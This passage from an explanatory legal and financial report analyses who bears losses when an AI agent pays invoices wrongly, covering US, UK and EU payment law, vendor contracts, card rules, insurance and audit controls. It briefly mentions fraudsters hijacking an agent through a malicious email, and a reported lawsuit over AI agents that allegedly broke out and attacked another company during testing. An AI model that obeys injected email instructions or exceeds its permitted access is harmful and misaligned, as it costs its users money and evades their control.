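A company that uses an AI agent is likely to refuse dual approval, as Choice Escrow did, because requiring two employees to approve every payment would remove much of the reason for having the agent. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, picks a weaker one and agrees in a record to accept the results, the law deems the weaker procedure reasonable, so the customer can't complain later that the bank should have checked more carefully.

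Under Virginia's current definition, requiring orders to come from a known email or internet address is not a security procedure by itself. A bank that recognises a customer's agent only by the address of the server it runs on would therefore have to refund the payment unless it could show that the customer authorised it.

### The exception for outside thieves, and the deadlines

A customer that loses at the second step can still get a refund under section 4A-203. It must prove that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, directly or indirectly, and that the order didn't come from someone who had got into its payment systems or obtained the credentials from a source it controlled. Whether the customer was careless makes no difference. If a thief copies the agent's credentials from the company's server, the company bears the loss even if its security was excellent, whereas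 the bank bears it if the thief got them from the bank.

This exception probably won't help the company when the agent itself goes wrong. Software isn't a "person", but an employee connected it to the account and gave it instructions, so the company would struggle to prove that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, even indirectly. A fraudster who takes control of the agent by sending it a malicious email has arguably also gained access to the company's payment systems. The drafters wrote the exception with employees and hackers in mind, and judges have yet to decide how it applies to an agent that reads its own email.

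If the customer wins, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest. The customer must take ordinary care to spot the problem and report it within a reasonable time, which can't exceed 90 days from the bank's notice of the payment. A customer who misses that deadline loses only the interest. On payment B's $45,000, at 5% a year, 90 days of interest would be about $555.

A later deadline matters far more, because under section 4A-505 a customer that doesn't object within a year of receiving notice of the payment loses the right to a refund altogether. New York's highest court decided in *Regatos v North Fork Bank* (2005) that banks can't shorten that year by contract. Anyone who hands bill payment to an agent and stops reading the bank statements could miss the deadline.

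### Can the company get a refund for payments A, B or C?

Payment A went to a real supplier from the company's own software with valid credentials. The company could argue that it never authorised a second payment of the same invoice, but the payment order would probably still be effective at the second step.

Section 4A-205 gives the company a better argument, but only if it and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The section covers duplicates, overpayments and payments to the wrong recipient. The procedure might require the bank, for example, to hold any payment with the same payee, amount and invoice number as an earlier one. The company would have to prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the duplicate if it had followed it too. The company would then owe the bank nothing for the second $48,000, and the bank would have to pursue the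 supplier. Here too the company has to report the error within a reasonable time, up to 90 days, but the penalty for delay is harsher because the company must cover any loss its delay causes the bank. Without an agreed procedure, the company itself has to pursue the supplier.

The bank does not seem to owe a refund for Payment B under the two-step test, because the company's own agent sent the order and it passed the bank's checks. Payment B looks more like a theft, but the fraudster never accessed the bank account.

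The company might have a stronger argument that the order named one business but gave another person's account number. Section 4A-207 lets the recipient's bank rely on the number alone, without comparing it to the name, unless it knows that they refer to different people. The company could still avoid paying if its own bank had never warned it of this rule, but to prove the warning, the bank only needs to produce a signed record containing it. Banks commonly include the warning in their account agreements.

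In *Studco Building Systems v 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a federal appeals court applied the Virginia version of this rule to a similar fraud. Studco received an email with new bank details for its steel supplier and paid more than $550,000 into someone else's account. The credit union holding that account had software that flagged mismatched names, but its staff didn't review the alerts. The court ruled for the credit union because Studco had not shown that the credit union actually knew about the mismatch. The ruling gives a recipient's bank little reason to review its own alerts, and it leaves the loss with the companies that were deceived unless they can find the fraudster and recover the money.

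The company has no real claim against the bank over payment C. None of the errors in section 4A-205 occurred, and nothing in Article 4A requires the bank to enforce the company's loan agreement. That would be true even if the bank were also the lender, unless the company had also restricted payments from the account.

Cancelling an order in time may be worth more than any claim for a refund. A customer can cancel a payment order by giving the bank enough notice to act before it accepts the order. An order that an agent sends on Saturday may wait until Monday if the payment system closes at weekends. In the example, the money left the account over the weekend, so the company was too late. It could still ask the banks to cancel payments A and B. If the banks agree, section 4A-211 allows late cancellation of duplicate payments and of payments to someone who wasn't entitled to the money. Payment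 C doesn't qualify, because the suppliers were entitled to the money.

### Consumers who pay from a bank account

Federal law protects American consumers more than Article 4A protects businesses. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, a consumer can lose at most $50 to an unauthorised transfer if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they take longer but report it within 60 days. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

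These limits don't apply when the consumer gave their card or login details to the person who made the transfer. Say a man lends his sister his debit card to buy $50 of groceries and she spends $500. He bears the loss, even though he never agreed to the extra $450. If he tells the bank that she no longer has permission, the limits apply to any later transfers she makes. They also apply if somebody obtained the card by fraud or robbery.

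An AI agent that overspends looks a lot like the sister. A consumer could argue that the regulation refers to a "person" and that software isn't one, but the consumer would probably still have to pay. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the business that runs the agent made it, the consumer had given that business access.

The consumer has a stronger case if a criminal hijacks the agent, because the consumer never gave the criminal access. The bank could reply that the payment still came through the agent the consumer had connected. The Consumer Bankers Association treats this as an open question. It also asks whether a consumer who lets an agent into their account has "provided" an access device. That second question could matter when the bank issues the agent a separate digital credential and the consumer never hands over a card number or password.

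The same white paper warns that agents looking for lower fees may move payments to newer systems, including some that use cryptocurrency, where it is unclear whether Regulation E applies. A consumer might not realise that the agent had given up their protection to save a few cents.

### Credit cards and unhappy shoppers

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits the consumer's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove that the use was authorised. But a purchase counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the legal position unclear at best.

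Credit card users can also dispute a purchase of goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Suppose a parent asks an agent for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old, and it buys one that can't run the school's software. The agent had authority to buy a laptop at that price, so the parent can't easily call the purchase unauthorised. The parent could dispute the charge if the seller delivered a different model from the one it advertised. If the laptop matches the listing, the dispute should fail because the seller did nothing wrong.

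Goodwin expects some consumers to try anyway by describing ordinary regret as a problem with acceptance or delivery. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Payment processors can also penalise or drop a merchant that has too many disputes. Large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small shop probably can't. A rule that seems generous to consumers can therefore make a shop pay for an agent's poor choice.

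Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, though unwritten, condition. But the airline sold the ticket the agent ordered, and neither the airline nor the card issuer can know what the traveller would have said if the agent had asked.

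### Is the bank's position already settled?

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that party makes unless they had told the bank that permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedure. It thinks the serious legal risk lies between users and the companies that provide the agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, writing five months earlier, concluded that the existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

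The two are closer than these phrases suggest, since the association also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its doubts are mostly about how the wording of the consumer regulations applies to software.

For businesses, Goodwin is right about most cases. Article 4A gives the bank two ways to hold the customer to a payment, and an agent with valid credentials usually satisfies at least one. For consumers, Goodwin's view is convincing when a working agent overspends from a bank account, because Regulation E covers that situation almost directly. It is less convincing for hijacked agents and for credit cards. For cards, the answer may depend on apparent authority, which will vary by service. Goodwin cites no court decision about an AI agent, so it seems too early to call the consumer rules settled.

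Parts of the industry want to fill the gaps with private standards before regulators step in. In a May 2026 press release, the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards said existing payments law is largely a workable foundation. It proposes borrowing three ideas from agency law: checking that an agent really acts for someone, establishing what that person authorised, and deciding in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. The outline for the coalition's June webinar with Meta suggested using "intent mandates" (records of what the user wants) and digital credentials that limit what the agent can do.

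Better records would help a consumer prove that an agent overspent, but under Regulation E that proof may not get them a refund from the bank. The man who lent his sister the card could have a signed note limiting her to $50 and still bear the loss. A credential that makes the bank reject the larger payment would protect him much better. The records would be more useful in a dispute with the agent's provider, where the main issue is what the user authorised.

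### Consent in the UK

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which cover both consumers and businesses, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that people usually give that consent when they enter a PIN or use a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the payment details, so a shopper who approves the wrong purchase on a phone has still authorised it.

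The bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The bank must also prove that it authenticated the payment properly. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to give up some of these protections, including the rules on the burden of proof, so a company like the one in the example should read its account agreement before relying on them.

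The regulations fit less well when the customer approves an agent once and it then makes hundreds of payments. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests asking first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, such as a £100 budget, and then whether each payment stayed within them. Under that approach, a £150 purchase could be unauthorised even though the agent had valid access. A bank would object that it agreed to check credentials and never saw the budget.

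Decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK banks, offer a rough comparison. Coyle describes cases in which customers had given someone else unrestricted use of a card and PIN. Doing so can make the payments authorised, but the ombudsman often sides with the customer when the pattern of spending suggests fraud. The ombudsman might be more sympathetic than a court to a consumer whose agent suddenly empties an account.

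### Philipp v Barclays and dishonest agents

Courts are strict with customers who personally instruct a payment. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave Barclays the instructions, and the bank phoned her to confirm them before it paid. She sued, arguing that the bank should have recognised the scam. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instruction promptly and has no duty to consider whether the payment is wise. The court allowed her to continue only with a claim that Barclays had done too little to recover the money.

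Earlier cases had held that a bank could be liable for following instructions from an agent, such as a company director, who was stealing from the bank's customer. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, explained these cases through the law of agency. An agent who sets out to defraud a principal has no actual authority to do so. The bank can normally rely on the agent's apparent authority, but not once it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. If it then pays without asking questions, it acts without the customer's authority and can't charge the customer's account.

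The AI agent in the example was not stealing from the company. When it paid the fraudster, it had been deceived but gave a clear instruction, much as Mrs Philipp did. An English court that treated the agent as a tool would probably see all 32 payments as the company's own instructions and rule for the bank.

The case is harder if a fraudster hijacks the agent. The agent's payment instructions then serve the fraudster, just as a dishonest director's instructions serve the director. A bank that saw obvious signs of this might not be able to rely on apparent authority. However, Lord Leggatt's reasoning depends on an agent who betrays the principal, and software can't be dishonest. A court would have to look at the fraudster's dishonesty instead, and it might find it simpler to say that the customer never consented to the payment.

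UK consumers have a separate right to reimbursement when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer. According to Freshfields, the sending bank must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the receiving bank. The scheme also covers very small businesses and charities, but not most companies. Coyle sees a gap when the fraudster deceives an AI agent and the consumer never decides whether to make the payment. It would be odd to protect people who are deceived themselves but not people whose agent is deceived. Extending the scheme could be expensive for banks, though, because agents can authorise payments at great speed and scale, as Freshfields points out.

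HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which opened on 14 July, acknowledges that the UK's 2017 regulations predate modern AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. It asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The Treasury also plans to remove the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the financial regulator can write more flexible ones. The consultation, which closed on 6 October according to Simmons & Simmons' briefing (2026), did not propose who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

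### The EU's new regulation

Under the EU's current payment services directive, too, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says there are no special rules for payments by AI agents. It expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

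A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this, but it is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament approved the agreed text in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, the text still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

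Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that most of the regulation would apply from the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer 2026. If it is published in early 2027, that date would move to around the end of 2028.

Under the regulation, whether a payment is authorised still depends on consent, but banks have more responsibility for stopping fraud. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that the regulation strengthens banks' duty to monitor payments and ties customers' refunds to whether banks meet that duty. Banks will also have to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. That would not cover payment B, because the fraudster posed as a supplier and the victim was a company.

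The rules on checking a recipient's name against the account number are more relevant to payment B. These rules, and related ones on liability, will apply six months after the rest of the regulation. Article 4A, by contrast, lets a US bank rely on the number without comparing it with the name. A name check could have caught the fraudster's account before the company lost $45,000. However, the warning would have gone to the software making the payment, so it would have helped only if the company had set up its agent to stop and ask an employee.

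## Can the loss be passed to the software supplier, the card network or an insurer?

A company that can't recover its money from the recipients or the bank will probably turn next to the vendor that sold it the agent. The vendor built the software, or at least chose the AI model inside it, and is easier to find than a fraudster. But the vendor also wrote the contract, usually in a way that limits its liability for this kind of claim.

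### What the vendor's contract allows

To recover the loss from the software vendor, the company must first show that the vendor broke a promise. Vendors typically promise that a product will work broadly as its documentation describes, but not that an AI model's output will be correct. OpenAI's 2025 business terms, for example, made customers responsible for checking output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. A company that bought an agent to avoid reviewing each payment would struggle to show that it had done this.

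The company's best claim against the vendor is over payment A, because most documentation for bill-payment software describes some check for duplicates. The claim over payment B is weaker, since the vendor can point out that the company never gave its agent the rule about phoning to confirm new bank details. On payment C, the vendor will say that the agent did what the company asked.

Two standard contract clauses limit even a good claim against a software supplier. One excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits. The other caps the supplier's liability for other losses, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic both used this cap in their 2025 business terms, with some exceptions.

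Suppose the company pays its vendor $30,000 a year. The supplier that received payment A has gone bankrupt, the fraudster has vanished, and the lender has agreed to overlook the breach for a $50,000 fee.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payment A | $48,000 |
| Payment B | $45,000 |
| Lender's fee | $50,000 |
| Less discounts earned on payment C | −$12,000 |
| Net loss | $131,000 |
| Most the vendor would have to pay | $30,000 |

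The company would recover less than a quarter of its loss even if it won on every point. If it had started using the agent only four months before the loss, a cap based on fees already paid would fall to $10,000. New customers therefore have the least protection, while they are still finding out what the agent does.

The lender's fee would be hard to recover even without a cap. Under contract law in the US and England, a party generally pays only for losses it could have foreseen when it signed. A vendor that had never heard of the loan could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fee. If the company had mentioned the loan, the vendor could still argue that the fee was an indirect loss, which the contract excludes.

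An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The indemnities in standard AI contracts mostly deal with claims that the software infringes a copyright or patent. A customer that wants one for wrong payments has to negotiate it, and a small customer will rarely succeed.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, similarly advises banks that work with AI platforms to agree in advance who bears the loss from a disputed payment and what logs each side must keep, and to ask AI providers for audit rights and indemnities. Goodwin expects disputes between users and agent providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The vendor may hold most of those records, so a customer with no right to see them could be unable to prove a good claim.

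### Claims outside the contract

The company might try to avoid the cap by suing for negligence. Courts readily award damages when a careless act injures someone or damages their property, but they are much more reluctant when the victim has only lost money. This is partly because one careless act can cause financial losses to very many people, and partly because businesses can agree who bears such losses, so a judge who allowed a negligence claim would be rewriting their bargain. Many US states apply this restriction, known as the economic loss rule, to disputes between a buyer and a seller. English courts make an exception when the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, but a contract that disclaims such responsibility usually prevents the exception from applying.

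A vendor's contract with its business customer doesn't bind consumers or regulators, according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reported in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In a case against the HR software company Workday, a court let job applicants' discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The law firm adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. A business customer could use that argument against its vendor, though judges tend to hold businesses to the terms they signed.

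A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. Neither the vendor nor the company using the agent could therefore blame the agent if sued, but the law doesn't remove a liability cap or create a new claim.

State officials can sue developers regardless of any contract's terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after 700 of its AI agents allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards. The case could influence what courts expect of developers, but it concerns agents that OpenAI was running. A vendor could share the blame with a customer who connected the agent to a bank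 account and wrote its instructions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not help a company recover money lost to an agent's wrong payments. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A consumer whose agent wastes €500 also gains little, because the directive does not cover lost money alone.

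### Should AI providers pay anyway?

A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The state's financial regulator has not settled on a rule. Its acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, indicated in June that it was still working out how existing consumer protections should apply to purchases by agents (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*).

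There is a good argument for the attorney's position. A provider sees errors across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own, and the provider can fix a fault once for all of them. If it had to cover losses from duplicate payments, it would test for them more thoroughly and spread the remaining cost through its prices. Otherwise, consumers would usually bear the loss themselves, because they cannot negotiate a better contract.

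Vendors' standard terms place the risk on the customer because the customer decides what the agent can reach and what to tell it. Vendors can also argue that their fees are too low to cover such losses. In the example, the company loses more in one weekend than it pays in fees over four years. A vendor that had to insure every customer against such losses would charge far more or refuse to let its agents release payments. Customers who knew that the vendor would pay might also take less care over their instructions.

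The attorney's rule seems right for payment A, where the agent did something that no sensible reading of its instructions allowed. It is harder to apply to payment B, because both the agent and the company's own arrangements failed. It does little to resolve payment C, because the company and the vendor would disagree about whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

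All the payments in the example were bank transfers, so card rules don't apply. They may apply to similar payments in future as more companies pay invoices by card, as in Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust. Consumers' agents already use cards. In July, Visa (2026) announced that AI agents had made live purchases from independent merchants in Europe, within limits the cardholders had set.

When a cardholder disputes an unauthorised purchase, the card issuer normally refunds the customer first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer may then pass the loss, under the card network's rules, to the acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. The acquirer usually takes the money from the merchant. This process, called a chargeback, does not require a lawsuit.

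AI agents fit awkwardly into card rules, which recognise two kinds of purchase: those the cardholder takes part in, and those a merchant makes later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a cardholder who tells an agent to buy a product when its price drops. The cardholder isn't there when the agent buys it and may never have dealt with the shop the agent picks, so the purchase fits neither category.

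Visa has gone further than Mastercard in writing rules for purchases by AI agents. Since April 2026 its public rulebook has required identity checks for these purchases and a digital token in place of the card number. According to Goodwin, a company that offers agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

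Visa's rules give the cardholder less protection. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article, quotes a rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's acts "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It also reports that providers must keep order confirmations for 120 days, and that neither network's public guide has a dispute category for agent errors. An order confirmation would prove that the agent booked a flight, but it would be little help in a dispute over whether the traveller wanted that flight.

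Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, so disputed purchases have to be handled under older rules. Mastercard sets its requirements for agents through separate programmes. In one of these, Agent Pay for Machines, Mastercard says that every agent has a credential and that software enforces an organisation's spending limits. It also promises "guaranteed settlement", which reassures the recipient but does not help a payer recover the money.

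Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* concludes that how liability is divided among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and sells tools for detecting agents, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but the missing dispute category supports its view. JPMorgan Chase has already begun blocking purchases by agents whose users handed over their credit card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

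### What American Express promises

American Express has promised to pay for some agent errors. It announced the protection on 14 April 2026, along with a set of tools for developers (Fortune, 2026). An executive told This Week in Fintech that a registered agent sends American Express a record of what the customer wants, and that the company stores the record and covers the purchase if the agent then gets it wrong.

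The published terms are narrower. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says the company will offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow. The protection will apply only to US credit cards. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a statement of intent that the customer authenticated. The specifications for registering agents were still under development when American Express published the page. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It can change the terms at any time.

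American Express may also refuse a claim when the customer's request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of such wording. A payments executive quoted by Payments Dive described a shopper who asks for a navy blue T-shirt and gets a red one. American Express could check that error against its record of the request. If the shopper had asked for a really nice T-shirt, nobody could say for certain that the agent had failed.

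If the company in the example had paid its invoices with eligible cards and a registered agent, payment A might qualify, provided the recorded intent was to pay each invoice once. Payment B might also qualify if the record named the real supplier. Payment C would probably not qualify, because thirty early payments at a discount match an instruction to take discounts where they save money.

American Express's offer still goes well beyond the rules at Visa and Mastercard, because it covers the cost of mistakes that don't involve fraud. American Express can take on this risk because it sees the customer's instruction before it approves a purchase and can decline a purchase that doesn't match. Payments in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, are at the other extreme. FBT Gibbons notes that x402, a system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed for agents,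 settles payments instantly and provides no right to a chargeback.

### Which insurance policy might pay?

Companies buy separate insurance policies for different risks. A crime policy covers theft and fraud. A cyber policy covers hacking and its consequences, sometimes including stolen payments. Professional liability insurance pays when a customer sues over bad work, and directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues the people who run the company. Wordings vary, but typical policies would treat the three payments roughly as follows.

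| Policy | A: duplicate | B: fraudster | C: early payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | No, since there was no theft | Possibly, often up to a low limit | No |
| Cyber | No, unless a hacker caused it | Possibly, if it includes payment fraud | No |
| Professional | No, since no customer is suing | No | No |
| Directors' and officers' | Unlikely to lead to a lawsuit | Only if someone sues the directors | Only if someone sues the directors, which is likelier if the lender demands repayment |

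Payment B is the only one with a realistic chance of being covered by insurance, and the agent complicates the claim. Many crime policies cover "social engineering", in which a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money. An agent is not an employee, and an insurer could say that nobody was tricked. Insurers also often pay only if the company confirmed new bank details by phone, and nobody did that here.

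The company could instead claim under the computer fraud section of a crime policy. US courts have disagreed about whether a fraudulent email is enough. In *Apache v Great American* (2016), a federal appeals court held that it was not, because the email was only an incidental part of a scheme in which employees had also made a phone call and approved the new bank details. In *American Tooling Center v Travelers* (2018), another federal appeals court ruled for a manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone impersonating its supplier by email. The use of an agent may help the company, because nobody made a phone call or approved anything between the fraudster's email and the payment, which makes it harder to call the email incidental.

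Even a successful claim may not bring in much. With a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $20,000 of the $45,000. It could then take over the company's claim against the vendor, but the same cap would apply.

The company should also check what it told the insurer when it applied. Application forms often ask who approves payments. A company that answered "two employees" and later gave the job to an agent has given its insurer a reason to refuse the claim. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication.

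### AI exclusions and AI policies

Some insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions make little difference to wrong payments, because general liability insurance mostly covers injuries and property damage and would not have covered A, B or C anyway.

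A more important exclusion, drafted by the US insurer W. R. Berkley for directors' and officers', professional and similar policies, removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. If the company's directors had a policy with that wording and shareholders sued them over payment C, the directors might have to pay for their own lawyers. The same exclusion in the vendor's professional policy would also hurt the company, because a small vendor may be unable to pay a large claim without insurance.

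Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI systems that perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy for AI errors with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, insures agents that pass its tests. Such a policy could cover payment A if the insurer had agreed to treat a duplicate payment as an error.

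To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how often the agent fails, so someone must first define failure. This is fairly easy for duplicates. The insurer can test the agent on 10,000 invoices and count how many it pays twice, and it could run a similar test for changed bank details. For payment C, the insurer would need the company to have stated how much cash the agent must leave in the account, and a company that had set this minimum could have given it to its bank.

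## What do auditors test, and who must answer them?

Even if the vendor, the card network and the insurer all refuse to pay, the company has to report the weekend's payments in its accounts. Auditors check whether the payments were within the authority management had given and whether the accounts show them correctly, but they don't decide who bears the loss. They put their questions to managers, who have to answer in writing.

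Many of the US rules apply only to companies with publicly traded shares, so suppose the company in the example is one of them.

### Did management authorise the payments?

Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what these companies' accounting controls must achieve. Congress added it in 1977, after investigators found that hundreds of companies had made questionable payments, including bribes, often from hidden funds. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), the controls must give reasonable assurance of four things:

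- Transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization".
- The company records transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of its assets.
- Nobody gets access to those assets without management's authorisation.
- The company regularly compares its records with the assets it actually has.

A specific authorisation covers one transaction, such as buying a building. A general authorisation covers a category of transactions in advance, such as shop managers' stock orders up to $10,000. An AI agent that pays bills works almost entirely under general authorisation, because nobody approves each payment as it happens.

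Payments A and B clearly fall outside that authorisation, but the instruction to take discounts seems to cover payment C.

A company can be penalised for overlooking a condition set by its board, as a 2023 case against the cable company Charter Communications shows. Charter's board had authorised it to buy back shares, but only through trading plans that complied with a rule on insider trading. The plans let Charter change the amounts later, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, said broke the rule. According to JD Supra's *Called to Account*, the SEC concluded that Charter had repeatedly traded outside the board's authorisation and had no reasonable process for checking whether its plans complied. Charter paid $25 million without admitting or denying the findings.

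By the same reasoning, the wording of an agent's instructions doesn't fully determine what management authorised. If the board had resolved to keep at least $2 million in cash, payment C would have exceeded its authorisation even though nobody told the agent about the limit. Without such a resolution, a manager could argue that signing the loan agreement implied the same limit, but the auditor would want evidence that someone at the company had understood it that way before the weekend.

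Some lawyers think the SEC applies this law too broadly. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* argues that neither the wording nor the history of the provision supports applying it to controls beyond accounting. In 2024 a federal judge largely agreed, rejecting the SEC's attempt to apply it to cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds. The dispute matters little for payments A and B, because rules about who can spend a company's cash are accounting controls on any reading. A check that keeps the company within its loan terms is less clearly an accounting control.

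### Who signs for the controls?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes named people responsible. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report. They must evaluate the company's controls and report their conclusions. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious control failings, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or employees with a significant role in those controls.

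The outsider who received payment B doesn't fall into that last category, but an employee who had changed the agent's instructions to help the fraudster probably would. The officers would then have to report the fraud even if it had cost the company only $45. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful.

Section 404 adds an annual report on controls. U.S. Code's *15 USC 7262* requires management to accept responsibility for the controls over financial reporting and assess whether they worked at the end of the year. The outside auditor must generally give its own opinion too if the company has at least $75 million of shares in public hands, though many companies with revenue under $100 million are exempt.

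The SEC has proposed raising that threshold to $2 billion. An advisory committee of the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, calls the increase too broad, according to the center's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026). If the SEC goes ahead, many companies could let AI agents make payments without an outside auditor ever giving an opinion on the controls, though their managers would still have to assess the controls and sign.

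### What internal and external auditors do

Internal auditors work for the company and usually report to its audit committee. They can examine anything that worries the company, including waste and poor purchasing, and can test an agent before it makes its first payment. External auditors come from an independent firm and have a narrower job. They give investors an opinion on the accounts and, where the law requires it, on the controls behind them.

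The main US standard for auditing controls is *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under this standard, external auditors can use the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective, but they must do more of their own testing where the risk is higher. Management must confirm that it didn't base its assessment of the controls on the external auditor's tests, so a company can't rely on that auditor to find out whether its agent works.

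External auditors often start with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from the original request to the accounts and ask the employee at each step what the procedure requires. An auditor following payment B would reach a step that no employee performed. The manager who connected the agent could explain how it was supposed to work but couldn't say why it accepted the new bank details.

Asking the agent wouldn't solve this. The PCAOB considers an explanation, even from human staff, the weakest evidence and never enough on its own. Watching someone perform the control is better, inspecting documents is better still, and repeating the control usually provides the most evidence. But an agent given the same invoice twice may produce different results, and inspecting documents helps only if the agent's records are complete.

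Auditors usually consider automated controls less risky than manual ones, provided the company controls access and changes to its computer systems. If an ordinary program rejects a duplicate invoice once, it should reject the next one too, so an auditor can learn a lot from a single test. But the PCAOB's standard also treats a control as riskier when it is complex or requires significant judgement, and both are often true of an agent's work. An auditor should therefore test an agent more like a clerk than a program, checking many of its payments across the year and testing again when the vendor changes the model.

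Near the end of the audit, managers must sign a letter stating that they are responsible for the controls and have disclosed every failing they found. An agent can draft the letter, but if the managers refuse to sign it, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion on the controls.

### Grading a failing by what could have happened

An auditor who finds a faulty control has to judge how serious it is. The worst grade is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error in the accounts. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. To help them plan, auditors set a dollar figure called overall materiality. Suppose the company's auditor sets it at $600,000.

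Payments A and B total $93,000, less than a sixth of that figure, but the failing could still be serious. The PCAOB says that severity doesn't depend on whether an error has actually happened. The auditor has to consider what errors the same fault could have let through and the total value of the transactions exposed to it.

If the agent normally makes forty payments a month, each capped at $50,000, the figures look like this:

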